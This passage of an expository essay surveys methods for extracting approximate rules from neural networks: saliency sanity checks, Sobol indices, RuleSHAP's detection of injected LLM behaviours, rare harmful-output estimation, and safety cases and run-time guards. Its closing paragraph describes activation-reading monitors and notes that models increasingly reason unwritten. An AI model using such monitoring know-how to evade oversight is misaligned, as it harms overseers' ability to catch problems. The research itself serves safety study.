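Larger changes create a different difficulty. A photograph with a grey square in it, or a sentence with a word missing, may resemble nothing in the network's training data, so if the output changes, the cause could be either the missing information or the unfamiliar input. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) avoids this problem by removing the supposedly important pixels from the training images, training new classifiers on what is left, and measuring how far accuracy falls. A large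 fall shows that those pixels carried information about the class. The result is weaker evidence about the original classifier, as with Miao and Matveev's retrained diabetes networks.

The usual remedy is to vary larger units, such as regions of an image, concepts in a text or attributes of a prompt. These are fewer and easier to understand, but the analyst has to choose them, and a rule can't include anything the analyst left out.

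### Gradient maps and their tests

A gradient map is a picture of the derivative of one class's score with respect to each pixel value. Reverse-mode differentiation computes these derivatives efficiently even for millions of inputs, but saturation is still a problem. As Fel and colleagues point out, the gradient often vanishes when the score is near its maximum, so the map can be almost blank for the images that the network classifies most confidently.

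Researchers proposed many variants to get clearer pictures. Some multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to 0 on the way back through each ReLU unit. GradCAM takes derivatives with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels.

People often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed why that was a mistake. They ran two tests:

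1. Replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compare the maps before and after.
2. Train a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them, and compare its maps with those of a properly trained network.

A map that hardly changes can't show what the network learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by GradCAM's. In the first test, their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Both looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained network.

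Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the signs of the values had lost almost all relation to the original ones. The example network shows how this can happen. At (0.9, 0.6) both derivatives are 1, so multiplying them by the inputs gives 0.9 and 0.6, which is the input itself. Changing the weight on x1 to −1 and the bias to 1 produces a different function, ReLU(x2 − x1 + 1), and the products become −0.9 and 0.6. A picture that showed only their sizes would not change.

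These tests have become routine. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says any explanation method must pass them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first test to a new kind of image classifier, and its maps changed a great deal. The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the original methods fully passed, and that numerical measures sometimes detected a change where the pictures looked alike.

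But even a useless method can pass both tests. One example is a program that uses the weights to seed a random number generator and prints the resulting noise as a map. Plain gradients passed in 2018, but in the later experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues, no method was clearly better than guessing at predicting how changes to an image would affect the output.

### Sobol indices for regions of an image

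Miao and Matveev thought Sobol indices practically impossible for large image networks because of the number of inputs. Fel and colleagues had already found a way around this, which is to calculate the indices for regions of a single image. Each region gets a random number m between 0 and 1, and every pixel value x in it becomes

m·x + (1 − m)·μ,

where μ is a baseline such as black. At m = 1 the region is unchanged, and at m = 0 it is fully black. The program runs the network on many of these partly darkened images and works out how much of the variance in the class's score comes from each region.

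Dividing an image into regions greatly reduces the number of runs needed to estimate total indices. With 100 random starting points, the estimate takes 100 runs, plus another 100 for each variable. That is 6,500 runs for an image cut into 64 regions, compared with about 15 million for the 150,528 separate inputs of VGG-16. Fel and colleagues spread their masks more evenly than random sampling would, and report explanations as good as or better than those of the best earlier methods, with roughly half as many runs.

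The example network's two inputs can represent two regions of an image, with values 0.9 and 0.6. The output is 0.3. If the baseline is 0, darkening the regions gives inputs of 0.9·m1 and 0.6·m2, and the first-order indices are about 0.26 and 0.15. The total indices are much higher, at 0.85 and 0.74, because the output is positive only when both regions are fairly bright. Covering one region at a time roughly corresponds to the first-order index, so it would miss most of each region's influence. In one of Fel and colleagues' photographs, the tufts on a cat's ears mattered only in combination with an eye.

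These indices describe only one image and its darkened versions. The same network's indices were equal for both inputs when computed over the whole unit square. Using a different baseline, or blurring instead of darkening, would also change the indices, and most of the altered images are still unlike anything in the training data. The indices can suggest that "ear tufts and an eye" belong together in a rule's condition, but they don't supply the rule. Someone would still have to define those concepts for other photographs and test the result.

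### Rules about the attributes of a prompt

Some researchers do write rules for language models. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, replaced the words of each prompt with scores. Every prompt asked a model to explain a topic related to climate, health or gender equality. The model also rated each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 attributes, such as how common, positive or interdisciplinary it is. Programs measured the answers' length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and a language model scored them for three kinds of misleading presentation. The result was an ordinary table, with 4,179 to 10,544 topics for each of five models from the GPT and Llama families.

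Nobody knows the true rules that govern a language model's style, so Sovrano inserted known ones. A program added an instruction whenever a topic's scores met a certain condition. For example, if a topic was uncommon and at least moderately positive, the program added an instruction to write several paragraphs. The extraction methods had to find 14 pairs, each made up of a condition and the measurement it affected.

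Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, first uses SHAP to estimate how much each attribute affects the output. It then grows decision trees that favour the influential attributes, turns each path into a rule, and uses a form of regression to discard most of the rules. Sensitivity analysis therefore helps choose the inputs and the rules, but the trees set the thresholds. When SHAP needs the output for a changed set of scores, the program looks up a real topic with similar scores. This keeps the changed inputs close to the observed data and requires no further calls to the language model.

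The table shows how often the top-ranked rule exactly matched the inserted condition, averaged over the five models. RuleFit is an earlier program that also builds rules from trees.

| Inserted condition | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 40% | 67% |
| Two attributes together | 32% | 72% |
| Separate ranges, such as a score of 1, 3 or 5 | 27% | 40% |
| All 14 pairs | 31% | 57% |

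Conditions with separate ranges were the hardest, as one would expect, because a box rule allows only one interval per input. Results varied by model, from 36% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 79% for GPT-4o. To find these 14 relationships, RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so an auditor who didn't already know the relationships would have many rules to read through.

RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit nearly disappears under a looser measure. Sovrano also checked whether the top-ranked rule picked out the same topics as the inserted condition, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. RuleSHAP had a median of 0.76 and RuleFit 0.75. Most of RuleSHAP's failures had only one condition or threshold wrong.

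The test favoured the extraction methods because the inserted conditions used the same 11 scores that the methods received, so the right variables were always available. A tendency learned in training might depend on something that none of the 11 attributes measures. Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the models without any inserted instructions and found, for instance, that GPT-4o explains common topics in simpler language. For Llama-3.1 8B, an average of 97% of the effects had the same direction on new topics. This is good evidence that the tendencies are stable, but a tendency can keep its direction and still have many exceptions.

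### Rules for parts of a language model

Other researchers revive the decompositional approach by writing rules for components inside the model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. These components combine information from different positions in a text. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, as XNNTab does, to obtain features from each head's output, then looked for the patterns of earlier and current tokens that activate each feature.

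The simplest rules are skip-grams, such as "if 'If' appears earlier and the current word is 'then', the feature is active". The program finds candidates by multiplying weights. For each feature, it considers 10,000 pairs of an earlier and a current input, and ranks them either by the size of the weights or by a derivative that measures how strongly each pair affects the feature. When pairs were ranked by the derivative, fewer rules identified more of the active cases, but they made more false predictions.

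About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with 100 that didn't activate it at all, and left out everything in between.

The failures resemble those of Saito and Nakano's symptom rules, which could go wrong when a patient had a symptom the rule didn't mention. One feature responds to the ends of web addresses, but much less if "twitter" appears earlier in the text. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this exception. Between 5% and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram also contained a distracting word of this kind, and adding more copies of the word weakened the feature's response further. Joining more skip-grams with "or" can't fix the problem, because the description must also require that certain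 words be absent. A few features depended on counts, such as how many times "games" had appeared.

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, worked with larger models, of up to 7 billion parameters, and treated internal activations as the inputs to vary. Their program, MechaRule, replaces a neuron's activation with its average value and checks whether the model's answer to a task, such as an arithmetic problem, changes from right to wrong or the reverse. It then looks for a rule that predicts when this happens, using conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200".

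Testing every neuron separately would be slow, so MechaRule switches off groups of neurons and splits a group only if it could still contain an influential one. In comparisons with exhaustive testing, it found 97% of the most influential neurons with about 2% of the computation. It can miss a neuron whose effect disappears when MechaRule also switches off others in its group, which is the old problem of interactions.

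Switching off all the neurons that MechaRule had found made at least 97.6% of the previously correct arithmetic answers wrong. But across six combinations of model and task, only 399 of the 1,749 neurons had a rule that scored at least 0.70 on new cases, on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement. The other 77% clearly affect the model's answers, but nobody has a good rule for when they do.

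### One set of prompts or every prompt

A rule that holds for 95% of the prompts in a collection describes how the model behaves on prompts like those. A rule about the model itself would have to hold for every prompt that meets its condition, and none of the experiments described here proves such a rule. For example, Sovrano's finding about common topics concerns requests to explain something, and it may not hold when someone asks the same model for a poem or a legal argument on the same topic.

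*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* describes GloVE, a program that writes rules to explain the verdicts of a language model used as a judge. The rules use concepts such as "harmful because of distressing imagery, despite a culinary context". One language model suggests the concepts, and another checks them against the words that most affected the verdict. For the judging model LlamaGuard, the rules matched 97% of verdicts on two sets of dangerous requests, but only 60% on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. When nearly every request is dangerous, a rule that calls everything harmful will also score well, so the 97% is weak evidence that the rules capture the difference between dangerous and harmless requests.

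The rules matched the model even less when the texts were altered. When the researchers hid texts from one data set between unrelated passages, the accuracy of another judge, Granite Guardian, fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of its extracted rules rose by 4. Rules that stay right while the model goes wrong must disagree with it on many of the altered texts, so they fail as a description of the model, although the paper counts this result as robustness. The rules did not help readers much either. In a study with 18 people, those who saw GloVE's rules predicted the judge's verdicts correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for a simpler method.

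Unlike the earlier networks, language models usually produce output that is partly random. The network calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Sovrano avoided this by always taking the most probable token. In ordinary use, the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer a thousand times and an unacceptable one the next time, so even a statement about a single prompt has to be stated in terms of probabilities.

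### Estimating rare outputs

If the rule is that a model must never produce a certain output, the rule's violation rate is the probability of that output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate such probabilities when they are too small for ordinary sampling. They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight artificial distributions of prompts, such as random Spanish tokens. For each distribution, they asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

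Each method could use only 65,536 runs. If random sampling found no hits, the 3/n limit would be about one in 22,000, which doesn't help distinguish any of these targets.

Importance sampling does better by drawing prompts from a different distribution, in which the output is more common, and correcting for the change. If p(x) is a prompt's original probability and q(x) its new one, each hit (a prompt that produces the output) counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, and prompts from the new distribution produce it half the time. If every hit has a weight of two in a million, the average over all sampled prompts is one in a million, the original probability.

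Sensitivities help find the new distribution. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses derivatives to estimate how much each token at each position would raise the target's score, then makes helpful tokens more likely. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss combinations of tokens. A second method changes the prompt step by step and takes the whole prompt into account. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens.

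Both methods have to find prompts that produce the output, and sometimes that is impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate. They also tried a method that needs no such prompt. It records the model's last internal activations for a sample of prompts, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat random sampling.

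That ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Their score is undefined for an estimate of 0, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that doesn't need this adjustment, and found that importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest outputs because none of the prompts it sampled produced them.

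The recombination method, by contrast, tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves towards the rare output in stages and multiplies their probabilities, so five stages with a probability of one in ten each give an estimate of one in 100,000. It was less biased, but it relies on a fitted model of the activations and sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. It did best, or tied for best, when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombination method did better.

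These experiments used tiny models, single-token outputs and prompts made of independently drawn tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied complete answers from models with billions of parameters. They fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling would produce a harmful answer. To see enough harmful answers, they alter the model's internal activations to make them more frequent, then correct the count by importance sampling. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and, as it writes, shift the sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare outcome. *Rare Event Analysis of Large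 Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is of little use for predicting the risk from another with the same meaning. However, using estimates for 30% of a collection of 7,725 reworded prompts, they accurately predicted how likely the worst cases were among the other 70%. The collection was split at random, so this result may not carry over to real users, who may ask quite different things.

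## What approximately correct rules can be relied on for

A rule that is wrong on 4% of the inputs it covers may be good enough for deciding which measurements to collect, but not for approving a flight controller. Whether the rule is good enough depends on how much harm its errors would cause and whether anyone would notice them in time.

### Uses that can survive a violation

Finding irrelevant inputs is one of the safest uses of approximately correct rules, because the analyst can check the result. Miao and Matveev checked theirs by retraining their diabetes network on the inputs they kept. A bad choice would have caused a large loss of accuracy, and they could have corrected it by training the network once more. A bank would need much better evidence if it used the same kind of finding to assure a regulator that its network ignores applicants' ages, because an input with a tiny sensitivity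 index can still have a large effect on a few people.

Rules can also suggest hypotheses about the data. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes between understanding a model and understanding the phenomenon it models. Scientists often want to understand the phenomenon, so Oh thinks approximate explanations are legitimate if scientists acknowledge their limits and test the resulting hypotheses against evidence. If real danger begins only when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.4, the 0.7 box rule is a correct hypothesis about the danger, and an experiment at (0.7, 0.7) would support it. If a hypothesis is wrong, the usual consequence is an extra experiment. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant, a mistake in Guo and Uhrig's ranking might have sent staff to inspect the wrong equipment first.

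Oh's defence is narrower than its title suggests. It assumes that the network models the phenomenon well and that somebody will do the testing, and it leaves out generative models, which include today's language models.

In debugging, a rule that points to a fault is more useful than a set of rules that reveals none. If a rule suggests that a network assigns posts to medicine because of a word in the sender's signature, a programmer can add or delete that word and run the network again. A false alarm wastes a few minutes. But a list of sensible-looking rules is weak evidence that the network has no faults, since a fault may affect only inputs where the rules and the network disagree. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in the explanations it defends, which may fail to reveal that a model relies on a misleading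 correlation.

### Explaining a decision to the person affected

When an organisation uses a rule to explain a decision, the rule's violations harm someone else. Suppose the example network handles loan applications, "unsafe" means refusal, and the network has refused an applicant at (0.9, 0.7). The lender explains the refusal with the 0.7 box rule. The applicant works for a year to bring x1 down to 0.7 and applies again, but the network refuses again because its output at (0.7, 0.7) is 0.2.

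The lender could have prevented this by running the network once at (0.7, 0.7). Only the general rule needs a proof. Advice about one particular change is a claim about a single input, so one test is enough to check it, as long as nobody retrains the network in the meantime.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to this whole practice. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model meant to reproduce most of the behaviour of a black box, which is a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box, so explanations "must be wrong" somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who can't tell when it is wrong has no reason to trust either the explanation or the black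 box.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. If so, a defendant who believed the linear model would challenge the wrong part of the calculation.

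Rudin therefore recommends calling such approximations "summaries of predictions", and using models that people can read when the stakes are high. One such model consists of three rules about age and past crimes, and predicts re-arrest as accurately as the COMPAS program, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant.

The claim that explanations must be wrong does not apply to rules that cover only some inputs. The 0.6 box rule is simpler than the example network and has no violations, because it covers only part of the square. The 90% argument also depends on the reader not knowing where the errors are. Thrun's method can show that every violation of the 0.7 box rule has both inputs above 0.5, so the reader can trust the rule in the rest of the box.

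Others replying to Rudin accept that explanations contain errors but deny that this makes them worthless. Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists often use idealizations, deliberate distortions that make a theory easier to work with. Physicists treat the molecules of a gas as points with no volume, and the resulting law works well at ordinary pressures. Sullivan aims to separate such idealizations from deceptive explanations. One difference is that physicists know roughly when the gas law fails. A fidelity score of 96% shows how often a rule fails but not on which inputs, so a rule reported with only that score is a poor idealization.

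Hatherley and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that people rely on human experts' explanations in medicine all the time, even though these often don't match the process that produced the experts' judgements. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with the help of an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when the system also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced its prediction. They were more likely to follow its correct predictions and to overrule its wrong ones. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

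They also report that empty explanations, which gave no information about the recommendation, produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. In one experiment, explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept the machine's answer without checking it. In another, people and machines together did worse with explanations than without them. A hospital can't assume that explanations would help its doctors, but it can run a trial. If doctors make better diagnoses with the explanations, the hospital has a good reason to use them, even if they describe the network badly.

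This reply is less useful to the patient or the loan applicant, who wants to know what would have changed the decision. Hatherley and colleagues mention a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about their own job. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Likewise, addressing the stated reason would not change the decision for the applicant at (0.7, 0.7).

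### Approving a safety-critical system

In a 2009 work on safety-related systems, Nusser demanded models that experts can inspect and validate, because some errors can't be corrected afterwards. Luke Muehlhauser quotes Nusser in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety. According to Nusser, safety experts distrusted neural networks even when their measured accuracy was very high, because they could not feasibly prove that a network would perform well on every possible combination of inputs. Verifiers have since made such proofs feasible for some small networks, including the 45 for aircraft collision avoidance, but Nusser's objection still applies to most large ones.

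Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, turned this distrust into requirements. Engineers who want approval for a critical system usually write a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Kurd and Kelly thought no convincing safety case for a neural network existed, which is why networks had been limited to advisory roles. They proposed that a safety case should establish four things:

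- The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning does not spoil what it already does correctly.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It never produces a hazardous output.

For the first criterion, they considered sensitivity analysis and rejected it as insufficient because it treats the network as a black box. They preferred methods that examine the weights, but many of those methods treat units as on-off switches and would not satisfy the criterion either. The underlying objection is to evidence from a finite set of inputs, so it would not apply to sensitivities that a verifier has proved over whole intervals. The phrase "or a safe part of it" also helps rule extraction, because proved rules that cover only half the input space could support approval for that half.

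Kurd and Kelly concluded that the most critical applications need both analysis and testing. For a small network, testing is practical even when a rule may fail on at most one input in a billion. By the 3/n bound, an analyst needs about 3 billion random tests with no violations to be 95% confident that the rule meets this limit. A computer that ran the network a million times a second would finish in 50 minutes.

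But safety requirements usually apply to hours of operation, not single inputs. Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour missions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If the system receives ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 per mission, so its failure rate per input must be below about 2.8 × 10^−15. The analyst would need about 10^15 tests without a failure, which would take more than 3 million years at ten tests a second.

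Butler and Finelli calculated the average test time before a system that just met the requirement would fail once. It was about 1.14 million years with one copy, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. The time is much shorter for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly, falling to about 1.3 years with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test. They set this case aside because such systems usually need more computing time for each input, and few of them control anything in real time.

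A small neural network is unusually quick to test. A thousand computers, each running it a million times a second, could complete 10^15 tests in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing made extensive simulated testing feasible. They warned that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is reliable. Marking is easy for an extracted rule, because the program only has to check whether the rule and the network agree. Choosing the test inputs is harder. If a cooling fault occurs on one mission in a million and the simulation leaves it out, 10^15 tests without a failure provide no evidence about that fault, even though it is a thousand times more common than failures are permitted to be.

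Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the number of tests needed. The first is to repair the program after each failure and extrapolate from its improvement. For one program, they estimated that reaching the target would take 23 repairs, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The second is to have several separately written versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Extracted rules can share even more of their errors. In the example network, boxes grown from (0.5, 0.5), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3) extend to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively in each input. All three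 rules wrongly classify (0.7, 0.7) as safe, so a vote would not catch the error.

Official standards have not resolved this difficulty. IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for validating systems at its most demanding safety level, even though another part of the standard recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

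### What a proof leaves open

A proof avoids the problem of choosing test inputs, but it only establishes what somebody thought to specify. Muehlhauser quotes John Fox's 1993 warning about formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and verify software. Fox wrote that their guarantees are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards that will arise. Nobody can completely monitor the surroundings in which a real system operates. Sensors break, users make mistakes, and a temporary hardware fault can corrupt the data that a correct program receives.

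Extracted rules are also limited because proving something about a network doesn't prove it about the world. Suppose real danger begins when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.0, so the example network is not cautious enough. The 0.6 box rule is still proved for the network, but in about 5.6% of the box, including the point (0.6, 0.6), the network gives "safe" when the situation is dangerous. Someone who relied on this rule to avoid danger would be wrong more often than the false 0.7 box rule is wrong about the network.

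Proofs can also contain mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. The false proofs in the 2025 verification competition provide some data, but they concerned rules designed to be difficult, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating a proof as evidence about the probability that a system has no faults at all, rather than about its failure rate. An assessor can then combine proofs with tests. Suppose the assessor is 99.9% sure that a proof is sound, and believes that if it isn't, the violation rate is at most one in a million. The chance of a violation on the next input is then at most 0.001 × 0.000001, or one in a billion. About 3 million tests without a violation could support the one-in-a-million figure, which is a thousandth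 of the number needed to support one in a billion by testing alone. The 99.9% is the weak point, because it is a matter of judgement until someone keeps the records that Littlewood and Strigini asked for.

Cost also limits how much of a system engineers can prove correct. Muehlhauser also quotes Bowen and Hinchey, who noted in 1995 that even in a well-known success for formal methods, engineers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system. They advised making development "as formal as possible, but not more formal". For a system with a neural network, this might mean proving rules for the inputs where a mistake could injure someone and testing the system on the other inputs.

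### Rules with no known errors

A common compromise is to tighten a rule until it makes no dangerous mistakes on the available data. Narteni, Orani and colleagues (2022) did this in *Sensitivity of Logic Learning Machine for reliability in safety-critical systems*, using rules learned directly from data, without a neural network. They measured how much removing each condition raised a rule's error, and used the results to decide which thresholds to adjust.

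They tried to detect fatigue in 15 people doing a simulated industrial task, using movement sensors, and to predict collisions in a simulated line of vehicles after the leader brakes. Fatigue and collisions were the dangerous cases. They tried three methods, which were growing a box around the dangerous cases and treating the area outside it as safe, shrinking a box inside the safe cases, and joining four learned rules with "or". The table gives the results.

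| Method | Fatigue: dangerous cases called safe | Fatigue: safe cases recognised | Vehicles: dangerous cases called safe | Vehicles: safe cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the dangerous cases | 0% | 20% | 0% | 34% |
| Box inside the safe cases | 0% | 6% | 0% | 13% |
| Four rules, before tuning | 6% | 75% | 5% | 55% |
| Four rules, after tuning | 0% | 42% | 2% | 45% |

Removing the last few dangerous errors for fatigue meant losing almost half of the safe cases the four rules had recognised. For the vehicles, tuning could not remove every error without losing more coverage than Narteni and colleagues would accept.

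They call the result "statistical zero error", which overstates it. They tuned the four rules on the test data, so the zero is partly a product of that tuning. The fatigue data were also limited. Fifteen people rating their fatigue every 10 minutes for three hours gives about 270 ratings, and the test set was a third of the data. Even 90 new dangerous cases with no mistakes would only limit the error rate to about 3%, and repeated ratings from the same person are not independent. Such rules might be good enough to decide when a worker should take a break, but they could not support a requirement of one failure in a billion.

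### Proved regions as run-time guards

Grese and Pasareanu use verifiers to measure sensitivity in *Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's current guidance on safety assurance. They define a network's sensitivity to an input as the smallest change in that input alone that alters the prediction. A verifier can find this change and prove that no smaller change alters the prediction. At (0.5, 0.5) in the example network, this smallest change is just over 0.2 for each input.

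These ranges are proved, with no gaps between probes, but combining them would still produce the false 0.7 box. Grese and Pasareanu have a separate measure, local robustness, for changes to all the inputs at once. The network stays safe when each input changes by up to 0.1, which proves a rule for the smaller box from 0.4 to 0.6.

DeepSafe is a method for proving larger regions safe. It groups data points with the same label into clusters, then uses a verifier to find how far from each cluster's centre the network's answer stays the same. A cluster of safe points centred on (0.3, 0.3) would give a distance of 0.3 in each input, which is exactly the 0.6 box.

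Grese and Pasareanu suggest using such regions as run-time guards. As the system runs, a simple program checks whether each new input lies in a proved region. The system uses the network's answer if it does, and otherwise can hand over to a person or a conventional controller, or shut down safely. With the two proved rules from the first section, the 0.6 box and the M-of-N rule, a guard for the example network would accept 52% of evenly spread inputs. The other 48% would go to the backup, although a third of those are safe. Low coverage makes the system more expensive and less convenient, but it doesn't let an unproved answer through.

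A rule about a network's output is useful as a guard, even though the system can find that output by running the network, because engineers can examine the rule's region in advance. If they know that danger begins when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.0, they can see that the 0.6 box is too large and reduce it to 0.5 before anyone uses the system. Kurd and Kelly proposed another kind of guard, a monitor that keeps outputs within set bounds whatever the input. It needs no extracted rules, but it only helps where engineers can recognise a hazardous output without knowing the right one.

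The first kind of guard suits networks with a few meaningful inputs. For photographs, the proved regions are so small that a new picture would almost never fall inside one, and language models have no comparable regions to check.

Developers of language models use monitors, which look for signs of trouble without proving anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs some that read a model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that such tools are becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their text. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that catches only some problems is still useful as an additional safeguard, as long as nobody relaxes the other safeguards because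 of it.
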